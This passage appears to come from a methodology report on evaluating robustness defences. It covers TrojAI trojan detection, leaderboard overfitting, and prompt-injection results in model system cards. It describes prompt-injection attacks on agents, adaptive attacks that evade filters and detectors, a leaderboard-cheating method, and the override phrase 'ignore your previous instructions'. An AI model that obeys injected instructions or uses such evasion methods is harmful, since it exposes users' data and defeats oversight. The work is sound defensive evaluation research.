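The two defences have similar average scores but very different strengths and weaknesses. The filter does well against known injections but fails against adapted ones. The recipient check stops most attempts to steal a file but does nothing to prevent deletion.

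The average also depends on how many versions of each scenario the benchmark contains. Adding two more versions of the deletion scenario with the same results would lower the filter's average to 15% and raise the recipient check's to 34%. One defence would then look more than twice as good as the other, although neither had changed.

An owner who knows which attacks to expect can weight the scenarios by how likely each one is. If 90% of attacks use known injections to ask for a file and 5% fall into each of the other scenarios, the filter lets through 5% of attacks and the recipient check 10%. If 80% use adapted injections and 10% fall into each of the others, the filter lets through 49% and the recipient check 14%. The weights should also reflect the damage each attack would do. An owner with good backups might ignore the deletion scenario and choose the recipient check, since its worst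 result for stolen files is 10%, compared with 60% for the filter.

But if attackers adapt once many companies have installed the filter, an average weighted by last year's attacks will overstate its value.

A worst-case score avoids this problem if the same attacker can choose between the options. Croce and colleagues cite a criticism that DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, averaged a defence's results over several attacks. If nine attacks never work and a tenth always does, the average success rate is 10%, but an attacker who knows about the tenth will succeed every time. The tester should therefore use the most successful attack within each scenario. Across scenarios, the worst case can be too pessimistic, because the attackers may be different people with different goals and access. For example, a scenario that requires an insider shouldn't decide the ranking for an owner who worries only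 about strangers.

A single score lets developers see quickly whether a new idea has improved on the old ones. For choosing a defence, a profile with a separate result for each scenario is more useful, because owners can apply their own weights. If one defence does better in every relevant scenario, is no more expensive and reduces utility no more than the others, owners don't need weights because it is the better choice under any weighting.

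Profiles can mislead too. Splitting a fixed number of tests over more scenarios leaves fewer tests for each, which increases sampling error. If two equally good defences are compared in 20 independent scenarios, each with a 5% chance of showing a false difference, the chance of at least one false difference is 64%. A developer could then advertise a scenario in which its defence scored higher by chance. The tester should therefore choose the scenarios and the main comparison before running the tests, and publish the results for every scenario.

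The owner of the email assistant might also consider installing both defences. The owner can't predict from the table how well the combination would work, because the recipient check may or may not catch the injections that get past the filter. The tester therefore has to run the pair as a third defence, with attacks designed against the combination.

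## Keeping defences from being tuned to the test

Once developers know how a testbed scores their defences, they can raise the score without making the defences harder to attack. They may do this unintentionally. A developer who tries ten versions of a filter and keeps the one that scores best has fitted the filter slightly to the test. Organisers can hide the test data, limit submissions or change the attacks, but each measure works against only some of the ways a defence can become fitted to the test.

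### How a defence comes to fit its test

| What the developer does | What it looks like in the results |
|---|---|
| Trains the defence on the testbed's attack examples | The defence does much better on the published examples than on hidden ones of the same kind |
| Lets the defence learn quirks of the tasks or data | The score holds up on hidden cases from the same source but falls on cases from elsewhere |
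| Adjusts the defence to the standard attack or to the judge | The standard attack fails, but another attack with the same budget succeeds, or a better judge disagrees |
| Submits many versions and reports the best | The winner's score drops when the organiser repeats the test on fresh cases |

Training on attack examples is often sensible, and adversarial training consists mostly of this. But if the test reuses those examples, the score partly measures memorisation.

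A benchmark's quirks are harder to spot. Suppose every injection comes at the end of a message. A filter that deletes the last paragraph of every message would stop them all, including the hidden ones if the same people wrote them in the same way.

MeanSparse's apparent gain under AutoAttack vanished under an attack built for MeanSparse, which makes it an example of a defence fitted to a standard attack, whether or not its developers intended it. Developers can also tune a detector to the scoring formula. TrojAI's leaderboard at first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which gives a penalty of $-\ln p$ for each model, where $p$ is the probability the detector assigned to the right answer. A detector that is right about 90 of 100 models, but always 99.9% confident, has an average penalty of 0.69, the same as one that assigns 50% every time. Capping its confidence at 90% lowers the penalty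 to 0.33, although the detector makes the same mistakes.

Reese and colleagues report that the teams soon learned to cap their probabilities and spent a lot of time on such adjustments. The programme eventually switched to ROC-AUC, which capping can't raise. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one.

### The best of fifty submissions

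Picking the best of many submissions inflates the score even if every developer is honest. Suppose fifty teams submit detectors that are all right 80% of the time, and the organiser tests each on 120 models. Some will do better than 80% by luck and others worse. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{120}}\approx0.037,$$

or 3.7 points. The highest of fifty independent scores is on average about 2.25 standard errors above the true value. The winner will therefore appear to be about 88% accurate, 8 points better than it is. If the organiser tests it again on fresh models, its score will probably fall back to around 80%.

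According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), this kind of error grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$ for $k$ submissions and $n$ test cases, so adding test cases helps more than limiting the number of teams. The winner's score would be about 4 points too high with 480 test models instead of 120, but still more than 5 points too high with ten teams instead of fifty.

The calculation assumes that the detectors make independent errors, but teams borrow each other's methods, and their detectors tend to fail on the same models. If the correlation between any two scores were 0.75, the winner's advantage would shrink from 8 points to 4, because most of the luck would raise or lower all the scores together. An organiser who can't measure the correlation can run the winner on fresh models and publish that score instead.

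### Learning from the leaderboard

The error can grow much faster if developers use each score to design the next submission. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how someone could climb a leaderboard without knowing anything about the task. On a test of 120 yes-or-no cases, for example, a cheat could submit 100 sets of random answers and keep the half or so that score above 50% by luck. The final submission answers each case by a majority vote of those sets. Each set matches only about 54% of the hidden answers, but the vote combines their small advantages and gets about 70% right. On any other test, the same vote would get about 50%.

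Hiding the test cases doesn't prevent this. A detector in a sealed container could compute its "random" answers from each model's file, then reproduce them for the vote. With $k$ submissions and $n$ test cases, the inflation grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$, so doubling the submissions inflates the score as much as halving the number of test cases. Rounding the scores doesn't help much either. By Blum and Hardt's theorem, the attack would still work if an organiser with 4,000 test cases rounded every score to the nearest 1.6 points.

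An honest analyst can make a similar mistake. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples set aside for testing. Each example had random values for 10,000 variables and a random label, so no classifier could average better than 50% on new data. The analyst kept only the variables that seemed to predict the label in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout because the analyst had already used the holdout to choose the variables.

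### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the developer and the holdout. The developer has the training data and asks the program how accurate a detector is. The program then follows these steps:

1. It compares the detector's accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points adjusted by a small random amount, it returns the training accuracy. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
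3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout accuracy with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise makes each response depend very little on any single holdout case, so the developer can't gradually work out the hidden answers. The number of questions the developer can ask may grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of overfitted detectors grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the simulation, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting to the holdout. In a second version, where 20 of the variables carried a weak signal, the analyst still found a good classifier.

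The mathematical guarantee is of little use to most security testbeds because their tests are too small. Under the theorem, an organiser who wants to answer 50 questions to within 10 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one, would need about 1.3 million test cases. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof aren't meant for direct use, and the settings they used instead worked with 10,000 cases. But on a test of 120 models, the holdout score of an 80% accurate detector would be more than 4 points off about a quarter of the time by chance alone, so detectors that hadn't overfitted at all would soon use up the budget.

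### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt make the problem easier with a leaderboard, the Ladder, that reports only the best score so far instead of an accurate score for every submission. If a new submission beats the previous best by a set margin, the organiser publishes its score. Otherwise, the organiser repeats the previous best score, and the developer learns only that the new version wasn't clearly better.

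One version of the Ladder sets the margin from the data, using the standard error of the difference between the two submissions. Suppose a team's new detector and its previous best disagree on 20 of 120 models, which makes the margin about 3.7 points. If the new detector is right on 12 of the 20, it is ahead by 3.3 points and the team keeps its old score. If it is right on 13, it is ahead by 5 points and the team gets a new score.

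The voting attack depends on learning which random submissions did slightly better than others, and the Ladder rarely reveals this. Each improvement also makes the next one harder to achieve by luck. In a test with 4,000 labels, the scores on an ordinary leaderboard quickly became misleading, while the Ladder's error stayed about as large as chance would produce without cheating. Blum and Hardt also reran a photo-rating contest from Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, using 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder's ranking was almost the same as the original. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the result shows only that using the Ladder wouldn't have harmed it.

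The Ladder doesn't solve the best-of-fifty problem. Blum and Hardt prove that no leaderboard can avoid an error of the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, even if developers fix all their submissions in advance. People with several accounts can also get around a Ladder that tracks each account separately. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed to keep the error within a given limit grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

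### Reuse often does less harm than theory allows

Some public test sets have stayed useful through years of reuse. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes two follow-up studies with surprising results. When researchers collected new pictures for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, the models ranked in nearly the same order as before. On Kaggle, public leaderboards predicted the ranking on private data very well, despite thousands of competitors. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined the practice of trying many training settings and keeping the best, and found no harm in about 60% of runs.

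Blum and Hardt suggest that a developer who uses the test only to check whether a new version clearly beats the old one is in effect running the Ladder voluntarily, which limits tuning to the test. The similarity of competing models also helps.

These findings are only partly reassuring for security tests. The photo contest had 3,600 cases on its public leaderboard, whereas TrojAI's hidden test sets had between 12 and 504 models. A ranking can also stay correct even if all the scores are too high. Inflated scores may not matter much to a buyer who wants to know which detector is best, but one who wants to know how many trojans will get through needs the correct score.

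### TrojAI's sealed tests

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, says test data should ideally stay in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. TrojAI's teams needed feedback before then, so the programme combined several weaker protections.

For most rounds, the testers divided the models into three sets. They published the training set, scored submissions on a hidden test set, and kept a second hidden set, the holdout, to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set. In February 2021, for example, there were 1,007 training models, 288 test models and 288 holdout models. Reese and colleagues compare repeated submission to a manual form of gradient ascent, in which a team changes its detector and, if the score rises, continues in that direction.

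The teams never received the hidden models, because NIST ran the teams' containers itself. The testers considered sending out the models and letting teams return their answers, but people could then have intervened or even solved the cases by hand. They might also have learned how the trojans behaved by inspecting the models. TrojAI wanted software that could check a purchased model automatically, so results that depended on a person's insight into one test set would have been misleading.

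For an official result, a container also had to be able to retrain its detector on a new set of similar models. This helps evaluators judge the method separately from any one trained detector, because retraining should restore a sound method's performance on new models.

Each team could submit about once every 12 hours, which still allowed about 60 submissions a month. The leaderboard listed every result, so teams got far more feedback than the Ladder would have given them. The testers also ran each official submission automatically on the public training set. A large gap between the training and test scores would show that the detector had memorised the published models.

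New rounds introduced new kinds of model and trojan, so a team couldn't succeed for long by perfecting a detector for one dataset. The testers also published fewer training models over time. In some later rounds, teams got only one clean model and one poisoned one, so they had little to memorise.

The programme's language-model rounds had weaker protection against tuning to the test than its earlier rounds. They had no holdout set, and one had only 12 test models. Large models cost more to train, but without a holdout set the testers couldn't check whether a high test score came partly from repeated submissions.

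### What the testers found

Reese and colleagues looked for two problems, which they call over-fitting and over-specialisation. An over-fitted detector has memorised the models it has seen, and an over-specialised one works only on the round its developers built it for.

To look for overfitting, the testers ran detectors from the February 2021 round on all three sets of models. The final report discusses graphs for three teams. One team, from Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers, began with a poor detector. Its next three detectors did very well on the training models and poorly on both hidden sets. The version after that did worse on the training models but much better on the hidden ones, and it passed the threshold for the round. The last submission from a team at the research institute SRI also did worse on the training models and better on the hidden ones than its predecessor.

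The test scores were not significantly better than the holdout scores, and Reese and colleagues conclude that the teams hadn't tuned their detectors to the hidden test set. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a few teams in one round. For a detector with 80% accuracy, the difference between two sets of 288 models has a standard error of 3.3 points, so the comparison could have missed a small effect. The result also doesn't show that the sealed test was unnecessary, since the restrictions may be why the teams didn't overfit to it.

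To look for over-specialisation, the testers ran detectors from three image-classification rounds on each other's models. These are the results for the Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers team:

| Round for which the team built the detectors | August 2020 models | December 2020 models | February 2021 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Good | Slightly useful | Poor |
| December 2020 | Good for several detectors | Good | Poor for all |
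| February 2021 | Good for some detectors | Fairly reasonable | Good |

Other teams' detectors were more specialised to particular rounds. One team's detectors for December 2020 did well on that round but poorly on the other two. SRI's February 2021 detectors worked well on that round but not on the earlier ones.

The Perspecta team's later detectors worked on a wider range of models, which Reese and colleagues see as a success. But the team already had the training models from the earlier rounds, so doing well on them again isn't strong evidence of a general method. A buyer cares more about how detectors do on future models. None of this team's 2020 detectors did well on the February 2021 models, and a holdout set from 2020 couldn't have revealed that weakness, because its models came from the same process as the test set.

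Reese and colleagues say that detectors easily overfit to the training data or to the characteristics of a round. Teams got better at using earlier rounds to make their detectors more general, but overfitting was still a problem at the end of the programme. Combining several detectors improved results on the test data, but results on the holdout data varied. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, probably because detectors from different teams made fewer of the same mistakes.

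### GARD's rules for evaluators and attacks

DARPA's 2019 call for GARD instead barred any organisation that won a contract to build defences from also working on the testbed, and left the tests to the government evaluator. This separation prevents evaluators from choosing attacks or baselines that favour their own defence, but it does not stop defence teams from tuning their work to the testbed.

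The call gave the teams plenty of opportunity to tune their defences to the test. They would get "ample notice" of the scenarios and could join the discussion about which ones to use. The government would define the set of published attacks at the start and revise it before each evaluation.

It is reasonable to tell teams the scenario in advance. The owner of a traffic-sign classifier knows what it is for and roughly how someone might attack it, so a defence should have that information too. Without notice, a team might fail because its software couldn't read the data, which wouldn't show how secure its defence is. Published attacks also have the advantages that other researchers have examined them and anyone can repeat the test.

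If teams know the attacks in advance, they can train on them, and a good score may not carry over to anything else. The plan reduced this problem by requiring the testbed's developers to add new attacks as researchers published them. A team that finished its defence in January couldn't have trained it on an attack published in March. Even so, the March attack would have targeted an older defence. Since defence teams weren't supposed to invent attacks, a team might not even have been allowed to devise one against its own defence.

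GARD's official evaluations would take place only about twice a year, so teams would have few chances to learn from the scores. But DARPA also wanted a testbed that other organisations could use, and encouraged some of the defence researchers to test their work on it. A team with its own copy can run a thousand versions in private and submit the best. Limiting official submissions doesn't prevent this, because the organiser can't count private runs. Hidden test cases help because the team's copy doesn't contain them.

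TrojAI's arrangements therefore protected better against tuning to particular test cases. GARD's plan protected better against biased evaluators and let teams prepare for a stated threat, but it also showed them the attacks. The call describes only what DARPA intended, and the actual evaluations may have differed.

### Attacks held back from developers

An organiser can keep some kinds of attack secret, as well as some of the test cases. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* proposed such a test for image classifiers in 2019. It used a varied set of attacks, including four new ones, and found that existing defences gave little protection against attacks not used in their training. Adversarial training still had this weakness in 2026.

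A tester can apply the idea without inventing an attack. Suppose a benchmark has five kinds of injection. The developer trains a filter on four, and the tester measures it on the fifth, then they repeat the process with each of the other kinds left out. If the filter stops 95% of new examples of the kinds it was trained on but only 50% of examples of the kinds left out, the 45-point gap gives some idea of how much less effective it would be against a new method. The kinds have to differ in more than wording. Fifty rewordings of "ignore your previous instructions" are all one kind of attack, so holding some of them back doesn't test the filter on a new kind.

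A held-back attack becomes much less useful once the organiser publishes it, because developers can then train on it. A tester can avoid this by generating new attacks for each test, as AutoDojo does. But a developer who has the generator can produce thousands of samples and train a filter to recognise patterns in its output, such as phrases its language model often uses. New injections will then contain patterns the filter already recognises. To prevent this, the tester could change the model that writes the attacks or keep one generator secret for the final test.

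It also matters when the tester generates the attacks. If the program writes them before the tester has the defence, they are fixed and can't adapt to that defence, even if nobody has seen them.

### Why hidden data is not enough

Keeping a test secret stops the developer from studying it, but doesn't show how well the defence would hold up against a real attacker who studies the defence. PIGuard stopped all of AgentDojo's fixed injections on GPT-4o-mini but let through more than a quarter of AutoDojo's. Keeping AgentDojo's injections secret would not have changed its result on them.

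TrojAI had the same gap. Someone selling a trojaned model could get a copy of the buyer's detector and keep adjusting the trojan until the detector no longer flags the model. Reese and colleagues list triggers that adapt to defences among the problems for future research.

An attacker can also make choices that the organisers ruled out. In TrojAI's April 2024 language-model round, the testers accepted a poisoned model only if its trojans worked more than 95% of the time. Detectors from four teams got perfect scores on the official test, but when the testers tried them on 12 models with less reliable trojans, the results varied widely and the worst was close to guessing. A trojan that works half the time might be enough for an attacker who can try a trigger many times, or on many users.

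Those figures are very uncertain because each test used only 12 models. The effect also wasn't universal. In an earlier round with question-answering models, the testers made a similar change and the median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05, although most of the weaker trojans worked far less well than the official ones. Those detectors had apparently learned something more general. In both cases, the testers found this out only by going outside the rules used to build the hidden test set.

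### Secret tests and open defences

It may seem inconsistent to demand secret tests while insisting, as cryptographers do, that a defence should survive publication. But the two rules keep information from different people. The developer shouldn't see the test cases before finishing the defence, and the attacker should see the defence before finishing the attack. An organiser can follow both rules by doing things in this order:

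1. Publish the threat scenario, the scoring rules and some practice cases.
2. Accept a finished defence in a container, and run it on hidden cases with little feedback.
3. Give the same container and its code to attackers, who design new attacks within the scenario's limits.
4. Publish the hidden cases and the successful attacks, then replace them before the next test.

Suppose a filter lets through 2% of the practice injections, 12% of the hidden ones and 60% of those written by people who have studied it. The 10-point gap between the first two figures suggests that the developer tuned the filter to the practice cases. The other 48 points come from the attackers' knowledge and effort, and keeping the test secret would not have revealed them.

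The scenario determines what the attackers may see in step 3. If outsiders in the scenario can only query the system, the organiser can give the attackers query access first and the code later, and report both results. If the defence uses a random key chosen for each installation, the attackers should get everything except the key.

Replacing the hidden cases takes a lot of work, especially when each one is a trained model, so organisers may want to reuse them. They can do so for a while if they limit the feedback and check the winners on a holdout. But outsiders can't check secret cases for the organisers' mistakes. Bhagwatkar and colleagues could find the faults in AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench because both were open to inspection. Publishing old test cases allows the same scrutiny, even if the corrections come too late for the developers who lost marks.

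If a developer repairs a defence after step 3, the repaired version needs testing on new hidden cases as well as new attacks, because the developer may have learned from the old cases.

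## Judging a published robustness result before relying on it

Someone deciding whether to deploy a model or a defence often has little evidence beyond the developer's own results. They must judge how strong this evidence is and whether it applies to the planned use, because the developer chose the scenarios and the attackers.

### What a result allows anyone to claim

Apart from sampling error and mistakes by the judge, an attack's measured success rate is a lower bound on how often the best attacker with the same access and budget could succeed against the same system in the same scenario. Anyone with that access and budget could repeat the attack, and a more skilled attacker might do better.

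Attacks may succeed much less often in use than in the published test if, for example, the tester let the attacker practise 200 times on the exact task but real attackers get one blind attempt. The buyer therefore has to compare the tested attacker's access and budget with those of the attackers the system is likely to face.

A failed attack shows only that this particular attacker didn't get through. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of an automatic safety check in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. No attack succeeded in 72 scenarios run ten times each, but a researcher's targeted attack later worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample. If the ten runs of each scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the commissioned test's result rules out success rates above about 4%, but only for attacks like those in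 the test.

### Four tests of Claude Opus 5

Developers of large models usually publish a system card with each release, which reports the tests they ran beforehand. In the card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), Anthropic gives results from four tests of indirect prompt injection. These are the figures with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts:

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
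|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark (28 scenarios) | Up to 15 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 attempts (estimate) | Not given |
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The safeguards are extra programs around the model. The coding and computer-use tests used probes, which check tool output for injected instructions before the model acts on it. The browser test used auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

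For the first test, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, asked human participants in a competition to find injections that worked on leading models. The testers then removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models. Nobody adapted these attacks to Opus 5, so the test is static.

The attacker in the coding test was Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from people. The testers tuned it against earlier models on the same 40 scenarios, then ran it on Opus 5. Opus 4.8, the previous version, let through 7.03% of Shade's attempts, more than twelve times the rate for Opus 5. Anthropic doesn't list the earlier models used for tuning. If Opus 4.8 was among them, part of the improvement may be because Shade was better fitted to the old model.

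For computer use, the testers tuned Shade directly on the test scenarios, but it isn't clear which model they used. The browser attacks came from professional red-teamers. Anthropic calls the browser test adaptive but doesn't explain whether the red-teamers could revise their attacks after seeing how Opus 5 or auto mode responded. It also doesn't say whether the attacker in any of the tests knew about the probes.

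The company says its adaptive tests favour the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the deployment and repeated attempts raise their chance of being detected. That is fair if the attacker has to practise on the victim's own system, but an attacker can instead rent the same model, build a similar agent and practise on that without alerting the victim.

### What counted as success, and after how many attempts

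The Gray Swan scenarios involve irreversible harm, such as sending out private data, destroying data or making an unintended payment. In the browser test, a program in each simulated environment checks whether the injection succeeded. For the other tests, the card's section on prompt injection doesn't describe the judge, and it gives no error rate for any of the four tests. A judge that wrongly counted one failed attempt in 500 as a success would produce an attack success rate of 0.2% even if no attack had worked.

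In the coding test, only 0.56% of Shade's attempts succeeded, about 45 out of 8,000, but those successes broke almost a third of the scenarios. The success rate per attempt is more relevant if an attacker can try only once, and the share of scenarios broken is more relevant if the attacker can keep trying.

The successes were also unevenly spread. In the computer-use test, all of the roughly 15 successful attempts came from a single scenario, where about one attempt in 13 worked. In the browser test, attacks succeeded in only 11 of the 129 scenarios, but in those 11 they worked more than 40% of the time on average. For the Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic gives only the overall figure. If that is a simple average over the 28 scenarios, 2.0% could mean a 2% chance in each of them, or a 56% chance in one and none in the rest. In the second case, a buyer whose planned use resembled the weak scenario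 would face a risk much higher than 2%.

The Gray Swan figures also stop at 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Opus 5 may not follow the same curve, but its attack success rate rose tenfold between the first attempt and the fifteenth, and the published figures don't show where it levels off.

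Chance affects these numbers too. If 13 of 40 scenarios are broken, the true share could plausibly be from about 20% to 48%. For Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, the number of broken coding scenarios rose from 8 to 11 when probes were added. The probes may have had no effect on the model's weak points, and the attacker may have been luckier the second time.

### What the card leaves out

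The prompt injection section gives no utility figures, so a buyer can't tell how many ordinary tasks Opus 5 completes with the probes or auto mode on, or how many harmless tool calls the classifier blocks. This is a serious gap in the browser result, because a classifier can stop attacks by blocking too much.

Red-teamers had ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios, in Anthropic's own product with its strongest safeguards, and never succeeded. If the scenarios are independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 2.3%, and this applies only to attacks of the same kind with ten attempts each. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* makes a much wider claim in its headline than this evidence supports.

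Anthropic developed the browser test itself. Gray Swan supplied the attacker for the coding and computer-use tests, and built the benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers. On the benchmark, Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards but tested competitors' models through their public services, which may have included extra safeguards. This difference could only have helped the competitors, so it doesn't explain why Opus 5 came out ahead.

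Anthropic reports that the browser environments did not appear in its models' training, but it does not say the same about the Gray Swan attacks or Shade's scenarios. Training on similar attacks may therefore have improved the results on those two tests.

The card also leaves out the attacks, which is reasonable because anyone could use them against models that are still vulnerable. Publishing the success rate for each scenario, the judge's error rate and the completion rate for ordinary tasks would carry much less risk. For earlier models, Anthropic had reported results from a live bug bounty, in which outsiders attacked the latest model directly. Such results would have filled the largest gap in the evidence, but the bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up when the card came out.

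### Why GPT-6 Astra's figure isn't comparable

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes a Gray Swan result. Within 15 attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Comparing the 8.5% with Opus 5's 2.0% does not establish that Astra is four times as vulnerable.

Sol appears in both cards, and its results show why this is a mistake. Anthropic measured 20.0% for Sol with 1,130 attacks, while OpenAI reports 27.0% with 1,810, including some from a later competition. The version of Sol may also have differed. OpenAI's result for Astra includes safeguards, while Anthropic's for Opus 5 does not.

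A buyer could compare Opus 5 and Astra by using Sol as a common reference. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's in one test, and Astra's was just under a third of Sol's in the other, which suggests that Opus 5 resists this kind of attack better. But the ratio between two models' rates can change with the mix of attacks, so anyone for whom the difference matters should test both models on the same set of attacks.

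Astra's improvement looks larger in OpenAI's internal test, where the success rate of indirect injections fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra. That is an eighteenfold reduction, compared with about threefold on the Gray Swan benchmark. The internal attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models. This training may explain part of the gap, and so may the way the tests count success, since one counts it per attempt and the other over 15 attempts. For one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training, but it doesn't report a similar split for injections.

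### Public competitions as an outside check

A public competition, like the one organised by Nasr and colleagues, brings in attackers whom the developer didn't choose. Zou, Lin and colleagues ran one of the largest with Gray Swan and describe it in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules in 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. The organisers then tried a selection of the successful attacks on 19 models. Nearly all the models broke the rules in most scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts.

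Many of the attacks also worked on other models and tasks. Larger and more capable models weren't much more robust, so a buyer couldn't assume that the best model on ordinary benchmarks was also the safest.

The selected attacks became a benchmark called ART. Anthropic had stopped using it by the time it released Opus 5 because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Those scores are evidence that the 2025 attacks no longer worked on those models, but much weaker evidence that the same attackers would fail if they tried again.

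They did get another chance. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a second large competition in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?*, and the benchmark in the Opus 5 card builds on it with new scenarios. The card's results for other models show how well such attacks carry over:

| Model | Developer | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
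| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only model in the comparison that Anthropic identifies as a target in the competition that supplied the attacks, and Anthropic warns that its result isn't comparable for that reason. The attacks on the models in the table were therefore apparently all developed on other models. The organisers had chosen attacks that carried over well, so a typical entry would succeed less often. Still, an attacker with no access to Luna could have broken it almost half the time using attacks other people had developed. Keeping a model private would offer little protection against such attacks.

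A competition is only partly independent of the developers. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta worked on the 2026 paper alongside staff from the British and American government institutes. Their involvement probably made the scenarios more realistic, but it also meant that the companies helped decide what counted as a fair attack. No competition tests the buyer's own combination of model, tools and permissions.

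### From requirements to evidence to reassessment

Whether these figures are good enough depends on how much protection the system needs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) therefore has the developer begin by stating which outcomes the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what assumptions these requirements rest on. The developer then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to reassess them after deployment, and finally explains why the evidence and the plan together justify going ahead.

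Setting the requirement first makes it harder to choose a standard that the results happen to meet. The principles concern misuse, where the user is the attacker, but a company buying an email assistant could also set its requirement first when assessing defenses against prompt injection. For example, it might require that a stranger who sends an employee ten emails have less than a 1% chance of obtaining a confidential file, and that the assistant still complete 95% of its ordinary tasks.

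Opus 5's published results can't show that the assistant meets this requirement. The browser test comes closest, with ten attempts and no successes, but its upper bound of 2.3% is too high. To bring that bound below 1%, the company would need about 300 independent scenarios without a failure, and the scenarios would have to involve email and the company's own tools. The card contains no evidence about the second half of the requirement. The company could commission its own test or change what the assistant is allowed to do. If an employee has to approve every message that goes outside the company, the model's resistance to injection matters less, and the company needs evidence about how carefully employees check the messages.

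The plan for reassessment should list the events that will make the old evidence unreliable. A change of setting can matter as much as an upgrade. With extended thinking, Opus 4.8 let through 7.03% of the attempts in the coding test, compared with 17.44% without it. In the browser test, however, thinking raised the rate from 17.8% to 31.5%. Someone who had approved Opus 4.8 for browsing without thinking could no longer rely on that result after switching thinking on.

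An upgrade can also improve one kind of protection and weaken another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the new model roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. But the model also refused malicious requests from users at the lowest rate of the models tested as agents and, according to the summary, is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. A buyer who only needs protection against malicious instructions in strangers' emails might welcome the upgrade, but one who offers the agent to the public would have to reconsider the safeguards against misuse.

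### Do test scores predict attacks in use?

A test can estimate how often an attack succeeds once somebody has tried it. The harm also depends on how often people try and how much each success costs. If attackers make $n_j$ attempts of kind $j$ in a year, each succeeds with probability $q_j$, and each success costs $c_j$, the expected loss is

$$\sum_j n_j\,q_j\,c_j.$$

A testbed estimates $q_j$ for the attacks it includes. At a success rate of 0.2%, 50 attempts a year would lead to one success every ten years on average, while 50,000 would lead to 100 a year. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* similarly notes that OpenAI's figures measure successful attempts in the company's test environments, not the probability of a breach in use.

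A ranking might still be useful if the systems that do better in tests also suffer fewer successful attacks in use. There appears to be no public evidence that they do. No published study seems to have compared the testbed rankings of deployed models or agents with the attacks they later suffered.

Such a study would be hard to carry out. Victims don't notice every attack, and companies rarely publish the number of attempts. Counting incidents alone would be misleading, because attackers prefer popular targets. A system that lets through 1% of 10,000 attempts will have 100 incidents, while a less well-protected one that lets through 5% of 100 attempts will have five. Deployed systems also have monitoring and other safeguards that many tests switch off.

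Tests don't even predict each other reliably. The Opus 5 card contains results for four Anthropic models on the same four tests, all with extended thinking and without safeguards:

| Model | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | Coding, per attempt | Computer use, per attempt | Browser, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
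| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |

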